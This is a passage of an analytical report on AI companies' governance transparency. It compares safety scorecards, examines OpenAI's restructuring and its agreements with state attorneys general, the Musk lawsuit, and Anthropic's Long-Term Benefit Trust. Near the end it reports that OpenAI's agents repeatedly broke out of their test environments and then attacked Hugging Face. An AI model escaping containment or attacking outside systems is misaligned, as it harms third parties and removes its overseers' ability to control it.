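Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The four companies that did not answer the survey (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all had poor governance grades, but their failure to answer does not fully explain those grades. Z.ai answered the survey, and reviewers knew of no case in which it had punished a whistleblower, yet it got an F. Alibaba Cloud did not answer, and reviewers mentioned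 its retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, yet it got a D-. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the panel can work out why.

Some reviewers thought there was too little evidence about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral to judge, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. A lack of reports could mean that staff are well treated or that they are afraid to speak. All three scorecards have the same problem when companies are silent about governance. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has not described them.

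The institute's remarks about authority within companies are more informative than the grades. It says outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. This question concerns the third level of disclosure, and DeepMind's published accounts of its councils do not answer it. The institute urges the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

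Reviewers made a sharper complaint about OpenAI, whose leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a rule reviewers knew about because OpenAI had published it. Meta's framework gave the board no power over releases, and xAI's did not define who makes decisions. A company that publishes a weak rule invites more specific criticism than one that publishes nothing, which could discourage disclosure. OpenAI still did better than Google DeepMind on both governance and safety frameworks, so its openness did not make it lose its place in the ranking.

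The institute also tries to allow for differences between countries by giving reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. Its criteria mostly suit American companies, which tend to publish voluntary promises. Chinese companies deal more with binding rules, government standards and draft regulations, so they may have less reason to write their own policies. The institute still recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each publish a safety framework and explain their governance structure, since the public can't learn who is responsible inside a company from the fact that it follows government guidance.

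Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the institute's index. The table compares their governance results.

| Company | SaferAI: governance overall | SaferAI: description of governance structure | Future of Life Institute: governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 50% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 25% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | C- |

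Google DeepMind is last of the five in SaferAI's study and third in the institute's index. The institute gave it credit for whistleblower protections that Google had described in the survey. On whistleblowing, xAI did better with SaferAI, which gave it 75% for its speak-up culture because its framework promised to protect staff who report violations. The institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy a very low rating.

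The scorecards also use evidence from different dates. SaferAI graded the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the company's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's index covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Wan and colleagues report that the average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. They conclude that the industry's progress has reversed.

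The averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed the test between the second and third editions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some of them harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The team also added questions about synthetic data, AI agents and how companies are organised.

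The set of companies also changed. The team scored 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, when it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six of the 13 did not submit a report, so the team wrote theirs. Companies that write their own reports can reveal facts that no outsider could find, so the 2025 average would probably have been higher if more had submitted one.

Even so, some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The drop from 58 to 41 therefore reflects both a harder test and some real loss of openness. Only nine indicators stayed the same, which is too few to show how much each contributed.

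Few of the questions concern governance. About four of the 100 indicators ask about it:

- how the company organises the staff who build and release the model
- whether an internal or external body reviews the main issues before release
- whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers
- what commitments it has made to governments.

The last three form a section on accountability that the team added in 2025. Earlier editions covered how developers made decisions about releasing models but had no section on oversight. A company could disclose nothing about its overseers and still score 96. The short form of the question about a reviewing body covers only whether one exists, which is the first level of disclosure.

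Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, published a chart of the teams behind their main model. None of the companies with the most capable models did. The three that did also had the highest total scores, led by IBM with 95.

### Whether grading changes what companies publish

Stanford's index provides the best evidence that grading works, because its team recorded what companies did during scoring. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company that also took part in 2023 disclosed something new, and some set up internal procedures for answering the team's questions.

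In 2025 Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores. The companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, from about 31. Some of the increase came from companies pointing out documents that the team had misread or missed, and a little came from the team applying its rules more consistently. But AI21 Labs gained 19 points in this way, and a company would probably not do that much work unless it cared about its score.

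Companies also disclosed more about how they protect their models against theft, a subject they often call too sensitive to discuss. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, although they had promised the Biden administration to take such measures. In 2025 the Stanford team found that eight of its 13 companies had disclosed something, and it credits the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two studies looked at different groups of companies, so their figures can't be used to measure how large the index's effect was.

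The Future of Life Institute's survey has probably done more for governance disclosure, because 16 of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing and the institute publishes the answers in full. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the winter edition and called this "a win for transparency".

Five companies answered the institute's survey again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not. The institute counts participation as one of its indicators for information sharing, so refusing can lower a company's grade. That apparently did not persuade xAI to take part. Its overall grade fell from a D to an F.

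Stanford's team received reports from 14 companies in 2024. In 2025 it approached 23 companies and received seven reports. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The last excuse is weak, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

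Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If that is right, a scorecard gives a company a reason to catch up with its rivals but little reason to get far ahead of them, and the company can publish less when its rivals do.

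SaferAI's study offers less evidence of improvement. It argues that public grading can motivate companies that worry about recruiting or their relations with regulators. None of the four works it cites in support is about AI companies, and one, presumably included by mistake, is an article about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, and both lost points on several criteria. SaferAI had published its first ratings in October 2024, so Google DeepMind knew that outsiders were grading such documents when it removed the names of its three councils.

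The institute's overall grades have not improved much either. Of the eight companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta improved, from a D to a D+, and four did worse. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel, so a lower grade does not prove that a company's conduct got worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a report on the index, opens with the companies' weakened commitments.

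A scorecard also needs someone to maintain it, because companies have less reason to worry about a grade that nobody will revise. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, graded companies on their efforts to prevent catastrophes. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to AI Lab Watch's use of evidence beyond what companies had promised in their frameworks. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, according to the institute, which has since had to add newer safety research to his list itself.

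Scorecards may influence legislators more than the companies they grade. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition of their index contributed to the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act.

### Two objections to the grades

Critics can object that the graders judge companies' documents rather than their conduct. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A grader who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for that promise. Graders can also underrate a company that manages risk carefully but writes little about it.

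SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that its scores measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company's score would not change if it promised an outside audit and then hired an auditor with no relevant expertise. The paper defends the method on the grounds that companies ought to be able to meet its criteria in public. Outsiders have no basis for trusting practices that a company keeps private, so the company has little cause to complain about a low score.

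G42's written framework earned it third place overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write the framework. Getting advice from the organization that does the scoring is an advantage, though it doesn't mean the scores are unfair, since the reasoning behind each one is public. SaferAI also says that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

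Neither of the other scorecards solves this problem. The institute looks at news reports and known incidents, which can reveal gaps between a company's policy and its practice, but it has to assume that companies' official statements are true. It marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though reviewers considered the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but it could do so only because the dispute had become public.

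The other objection is that some criteria assume the developer keeps control of its model, while developers of open models let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, the institute asks whether companies stop users from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly prevent once the model is running on someone else's computer. Mistral, which has released many open models, could reasonably say that this indicator puts it at a disadvantage.

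Releasing open models does not explain Mistral's F for governance. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy, explain its legal structure or answer a survey however it distributes its models. Stanford's index also does not support the idea that graders are biased against open models. Among companies that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Stanford graded Mistral on Medium 3, which is not an open model, and the company's score still fell by 37 points from the year before. In July 2026, two years after Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company still had none.

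## Open letters, attorneys general and courts: the governance of OpenAI

Mistral broke its promise to publish a safety framework and faced little consequence beyond a bad grade. OpenAI cannot ignore outsiders as easily because a charity controls it, and American state officials can take a charity's directors to court. OpenAI first offered its governing documents to anyone who asked, but later refused to provide them. Since 2025 it has had to describe parts of its governance in signed agreements and sworn testimony.

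### The offer on the tax return

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file a yearly return, Form 990, which they must let the public inspect. Organisations also report on the form whether they made their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available, though federal tax law does not require them to release these. On the 2021 version of the form, OpenAI answered, "Documents available upon request."

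Wired took up the offer and reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had refused (summarised in Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents*, 2024). A spokesman, Niko Felix, indicated that the policy had changed since 2022 and now matched the industry's practice of not handing out internal documents. That may be normal for a technology company, but a charity still controlled OpenAI, and its directors had dismissed and then reinstated their chief executive two months earlier. The documents would have shown what powers the directors had under the bylaws and what the conflict-of-interest policy required him to tell them about his other investments.

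OpenAI is still required to file a *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. In the 2024 return, the nonprofit listed nine voting directors and counted eight of them as independent. Each director worked about five hours a week for the nonprofit without pay, but related organisations paid the eight independent directors between $53,494 and $143,702 each. These organisations were presumably OpenAI's for-profit companies, so the directors would have been paid by the business they were supposed to oversee.

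Readers can also compare the returns from year to year. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that in 2023 OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The mission statement in the 2024 return drops "safely", though the word still appears where the form describes the nonprofit's work. The change matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI later promised California it would keep. But the scholar could spot the change only because the law requires OpenAI to publish the return.

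### The dismissal of Sam Altman and the missing report

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications". It published no examples. A political campaign's website, Czarnik for Senate (2026), summarizes later reporting and links the phrase to allegations in internal memos. According to the same summary, hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board then changed its membership and commissioned an independent review of his conduct.

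The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. OpenAI said the firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings in a blog post and returned Altman to the board. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm found the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, without explaining what caused it, and ruled out other causes, including product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances.

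So the public learned what the board had decided and that lawyers thought it was entitled to do so, but not why it had made the decision. The directors who had dismissed Altman could say, based on the summary, that they had acted within their powers, and Altman could say that he had done nothing that required his dismissal.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the firm never wrote a full report, according to Tech Brew, though many people had assumed that OpenAI was keeping one private. Six insiders told the magazine that the firm's findings were deliberately left unwritten to keep the allegations about Altman's honesty from coming out. A firm might also report orally for more ordinary reasons, for example because a written report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Either way, the only published account of the findings is the one OpenAI chose to release, and nobody can compare it with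 a full report.

Some of the material behind the dismissal eventually came out. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by staff including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. The New Yorker's reporters described the memos as an "accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The memos are accusations by colleagues, one of whom now runs a competitor, and WilmerHale's view of them remains unknown.

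OpenAI has also published little about Altman's outside investments. Its new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. In a May letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details.

### The campaign over the restructuring

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit controlled it and capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original investment in Microsoft's case. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. By 2024 investors wanted a more ordinary corporate structure, and the $6.6 billion they invested that autumn would become debt if OpenAI kept the old one. In December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control, while the nonprofit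 did charitable work in health care, education and science.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, was already suing OpenAI when more than 50 leaders of Californian nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025. They asked him to ensure that OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair price for what it was giving up. Later that month a group called Not For Private Gain published a letter to Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025), *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. OpenAI had released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements the year before, which must have made it easier to sign.

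Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports that, unlike those behind the earlier efforts, this letter's signatories asked the two officials to step in independently of Musk's case and opposed the plan however much money the nonprofit received. If the nonprofit exists to keep control of a dangerous technology, selling that control defeats its purpose.

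On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Fortune (2025) called this an about-face and noted that the original plan had many critics, including regulators and AI safety advocates. Jennings later said that she and Bonta had prompted the change. She was in a position to know, but she also had a reason to take credit.

OpenAI's announcement left out most of what its critics wanted to know. A week later, Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a table of the old structure's safeguards, which listed the new plan's effect on several of them as "Unknown". The group worried most about the directors' legal duty. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests, but do not have to put the public purpose first. The nonprofit could therefore appoint every director of the new company without any of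 them having a duty to put the mission ahead of profit.

In June two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published the *OpenAI Files*, a compilation of publicly documented concerns about the company's restructuring, leadership and conflicts of interest. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said in the announcement by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit structure created a legal obligation "to every reader of this report". The directors owe duties to the public, but an ordinary reader generally can't sue to enforce them. The compilation was useful because it collected scattered information. Not For Private Gain, for example, later cited its page on directors' business interests when questioning their independence.

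The largest letter came on 4 August 2025. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that helped organise it, counted more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart, nine former OpenAI staff and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. The signatories asked for "at least a basic level of transparency" (quoted in Futurism) about how the change would affect OpenAI's legal commitments. They also put seven questions to the company but could not force it to reply.

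### What the attorneys general could demand

Attorneys General Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California had legal authority to oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and it also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

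Either official could have opposed the restructuring in court. OpenAI badly needed their consent because of the terms of its funding, so they could expect to receive the documents they requested. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, and it lasted more than a year. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

Bonta's terms also discouraged OpenAI from withholding information. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, makes his decision not to object conditional on the company having withheld no material facts. If it had withheld any, Bonta could argue that he was free to object. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute. Jennings said after the deal that her office was not shy about going to court, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

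Delaware's terms are almost the same. They commit OpenAI to letting its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep its power over who sits on the board of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A majority of directors must be independent, as must every member of the audit, compensation and nominating committees, but the board itself decides who qualifies as independent.

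The most extensive terms cover the Safety and Security Committee, which had existed since May 2024. OpenAI had already announced that the committee could delay a launch, but the company could have changed that at any time. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can require extra precautions or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend board meetings and must receive the information directors get. OpenAI must notify Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority.

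Several of these provisions give information only to the attorneys general. California receives the contract on the committee's approval right. Members of the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. Bonta gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and he can charge the nonprofit for experts to study the proposed change. The public gets the memorandum, the OpenAI Charter (a statement of principles that the company must publish) and a report at least once a year on progress toward the mission.

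A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's full powers, but the memorandum quotes only one passage of it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the rest in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI had not done so by September 2026, so outsiders know the main things the committee may do but can't read the rule that defines its limits.

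### What became of the seven questions

The attorneys general's terms covered many of the issues raised in the August letter, though they had not set out to answer it. Other answers came from the new company's certificate of incorporation and from OpenAI's announcements on the day the deal closed. The table gives the position on each question.

| What the August 2025 letter asked about | Answered? | What the public knows |
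|---|---|---|
| The legal duty to put the mission first | Yes | It applies to safety and security decisions; on other matters directors may weigh shareholders' interests |
| Whether the nonprofit would lose power | Mostly | It appoints all the company's directors and can block releases, but no longer manages the business |
| Directors' financial conflicts of interest | Barely | OpenAI must have a conflict policy; its details were still private in September 2026 |
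| The caps on investors' profits | Partly | The caps are gone; OpenAI had not published their terms when it removed them |
| Selling AGI commercially | Yes | The nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to govern AGI |
| The commitment to the Charter | Partly | The company must publish it; how OpenAI would apply its hardest promise is unknown |
| The operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary | Barely | The clause on the mission is public; the contracts that now link the two bodies are private |

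On the second question, the company's certificate of incorporation revealed that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum does not mention this. Not For Private Gain points out that this power puts some pressure on a director who cares more about the mission than shareholders would like. The nonprofit's stake, 26% of the shares at the time, makes such a vote harder to win.

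OpenAI responded to the question about profit caps by replacing the caps. Under the old structure, any profits above them would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In 2025 OpenAI said only that the warrant meant "significant additional equity". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported in December that the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025 included $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. If these rights are the warrant, its value took more than a year to become public.

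The warrant could also affect safety decisions, because the committee that can halt a release belongs to a nonprofit that will receive more shares only if the company grows fast enough. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The concern is reasonable given the size of the sum, though the committee's members would not personally receive the shares.

The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. Amodei had pressed for this clause. According to Tech Brew, he wrote in notes obtained by The New Yorker that he discovered, as Microsoft's 2019 investment deal closed, that Microsoft could veto any such merger. The veto had not been made public, although the promise had been public for years. An official in Jennings's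 office called the Charter one of the key concessions she had won. But the certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise, so the company may not be legally bound to keep it.

The question about conflicts of interest produced the least disclosure. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that there was no public confirmation that the company's three independent committees existed, or of who sat on them. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The board decides whether they count as independent, and it has not published the standard it uses.

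### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. His lawsuit accused Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business out of it. A federal court in Oakland tried the case over three weeks in the spring of 2026.

A lawsuit can bring out information in several ways. A plaintiff can attach documents to the complaint, which is how the founders' emails about DeepMind and an "AGI dictatorship" became public. Musk already had them because he was on the correspondence. Before the trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. At the trial, witnesses testify under oath. The most useful evidence about governance came from two of OpenAI's own witnesses.

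Kolter testified on 12 May that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Previously, outsiders knew that the committee could delay a release but not whether it ever had. Critics had doubted that the nonprofit used its powers. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

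Kolter's evidence weakens that criticism but does not fully answer it. As far as Not For Private Gain could establish, he gave no reasons for the two delays, so it is unclear whether the committee stopped something dangerous or waited a few days for paperwork. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respected the committee, or that it never asked much of them.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit's role in a way that supports the critics. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". This accurately describes who employs the researchers, but Taylor did not mention that the nonprofit has the final say on safety under the agreements OpenAI had signed seven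 months earlier.

The trial also did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they had not ruled on the merits. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case, saying there was substantial evidence for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

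The deadline for suing depended on the claim. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) lists the deadlines as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and Musk sued in 2024. He called his loss a technicality and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, according to *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (The Daily Record, 2026).

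The time limit makes governance disclosure legally important. A donor who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose has only a few years to find out about the change and sue. The limit probably did not hurt Musk, who had been on the board and had discussed a for-profit company with the other founders. A smaller donor who depended on the documents OpenAI refused to give Wired would be worse off.

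### OpenAI's case for its structure

OpenAI argues that it has kept the nonprofit in charge and made it wealthy. In a letter to Bonta defending the revised plan, quoted in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the company wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for a substantial stake in the new company and get access to the company's technology and staff. OpenAI has since described the nonprofit as the largest long-term beneficiary of its success.

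The figures support the claim about money. On its 2024 tax return, the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million, a total that included nothing close to the actual value of its stake in the for-profit business. By the end of 2025, its equity alone was worth about $140 billion. Its grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

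Supporters of the new structure can argue that investors would not have funded a laboratory at this scale on the old terms, as the conditions on the 2024 investment suggest, so a pure nonprofit would have had little technology to govern. They can add that the nonprofit keeps the powers that matter most for its mission, over appointments and safety, and leaves the rest to people who run a business. Jennings accepted a version of this argument. She wanted OpenAI to remain a global innovator, and said the agreements reinforced the guardrails on its technology.

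Critics reply that nearly the same people govern the Foundation and the company it controls. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board by October 2026. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, whose appointment in September met a requirement to add a second director from outside the company's board within a year. The other nine must put the mission first when they act for the nonprofit, but when they act for the company they must balance it against investors' interests on everything except safety and security. They must take yearly training on how to do this, which the company's compliance chief helps provide.

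OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing more. If the nonprofit's directors have ever overruled the company, an account of one such case would be better evidence of the nonprofit's control than the share structure is.

### What letters obtained and what legal power obtained

As far as the public record shows, the campaigners' letters did not get OpenAI to publish any governing documents. Any influence they had came through the attorneys general. Jennings had started her review ten months before the August letter, and her aims included preserving the nonprofit's control and the priority of its safety mission, so she would probably have pursued both without the letters. The letters may have mattered more for narrower points such as the Charter, which ordinary company law would not have led her to ask about.

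Legal power produced commitments that OpenAI cannot drop without risking a lawsuit. It also moved a good deal of information out of public view, since documents that nobody else saw could satisfy the officials. The agreements do not require OpenAI to publish the safety committee's decisions. The committee's delay of two models became public only because a lawyer questioned Kolter in a case that Musk lost. Lawyers ask about what they need to prove, so testimony like this can leave out the facts that matter most to everyone else.

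In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked what was publicly known about each of the twenty commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It had doubts about the other seven, two of which were not yet due. Only the participants know, for example, whether the regular meetings with Bonta's office take place.

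The committee's role in the Hugging Face attack is also unknown. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments more than once before they attacked Hugging Face in July. The agreements give the committee oversight of this kind of work, and OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. But the group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It asked OpenAI to explain this in its first yearly report on the mission, due that autumn, and to give the dates and reasons for every release the committee had delayed.

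## Securities filings: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it does not file the annual tax return that OpenAI's nonprofit must publish, and no attorney general has the kind of authority over it that California and Delaware used on OpenAI. But it makes a similar promise that people with no financial stake in the company, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. For three years outsiders knew the trust mainly from Anthropic's announcements and a certificate that one researcher ordered from Delaware. Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the trust until October 2026, when it filed to go public.

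### How the trust works

In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors. In 2023, Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of its directors, and issued it only to the trust. The five trustees own no part of the company, so the people choosing these directors gain nothing when the shares rise.

Anthropic's argument began with externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who have no dealings with a company. Bystanders harmed by an AI model, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain over price and terms, and Anthropic thought the harms could be very large. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on rare, extreme decisions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

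Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, an unusual legal form that Delaware allows. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's exists to pursue the same aim as the company, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. The trust agreement therefore has to give someone else the right to enforce it, and critics later worried about Anthropic's choice of enforcers.

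### What Anthropic published in 2023

The September 2023 announcement covered the first two levels of disclosure and part of the third. Anthropic named the five trustees, whom its board had picked after a year-long search: Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. They would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The number of directors they could elect would grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years.

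Anthropic said that because the trust was an experiment, it had included "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. It did not say how large those supermajorities had to be.

The next month, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gave a fuller account on a Harvard Law School forum on corporate governance. The three lawyers disclosed that they had served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing the trust, so they knew the documents well but were not neutral. Trustees could ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company could refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees would get advance notice of some major board decisions, and they had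 to consult the directors and the chief executive before choosing a new trustee. The company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough.

Morley and colleagues also set out three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, the trustees and directors could agree on one (but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board), or a supermajority of stockholders could act alone. The lawyers called the last route a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees and said the required majority would rise over time, but they too did not give its size.

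The trustees' independence depends heavily on the share of votes investors need to rewrite the trust. At 60%, trustees would know that investors might take away their power after a single unwelcome decision, while at 95% they could ignore investors' objections.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even after it had appointed three of the five directors. This was accurate but narrow, since those three directors would be a majority of the board, and a majority can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought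 a repeat of the OpenAI crisis was possible. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was telling investors that it was not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

In the spring of 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, argued against taking the trust at face value in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Stockholders could overrule the trustees with a majority of unknown size, and a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid provoking those investors. Anthropic knew the required percentage but had not published it. Stein-Perlman could think of no downside to publishing it, so he suspected that it would look bad.

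That last step is the weakest. Companies keep documents private out of habit or on their lawyers' advice, and the percentages turned out to be fairly high when Stein-Perlman found them. But his complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on that step. He objected that outsiders could not tell how much power the trustees had. He did not argue that they should have as much as possible, and he accepted that some other group might reasonably be able to step in if the trust collapsed. One reader went further, replying that most governance bodies work poorly, so outsiders should assume this one would too until Anthropic showed otherwise.

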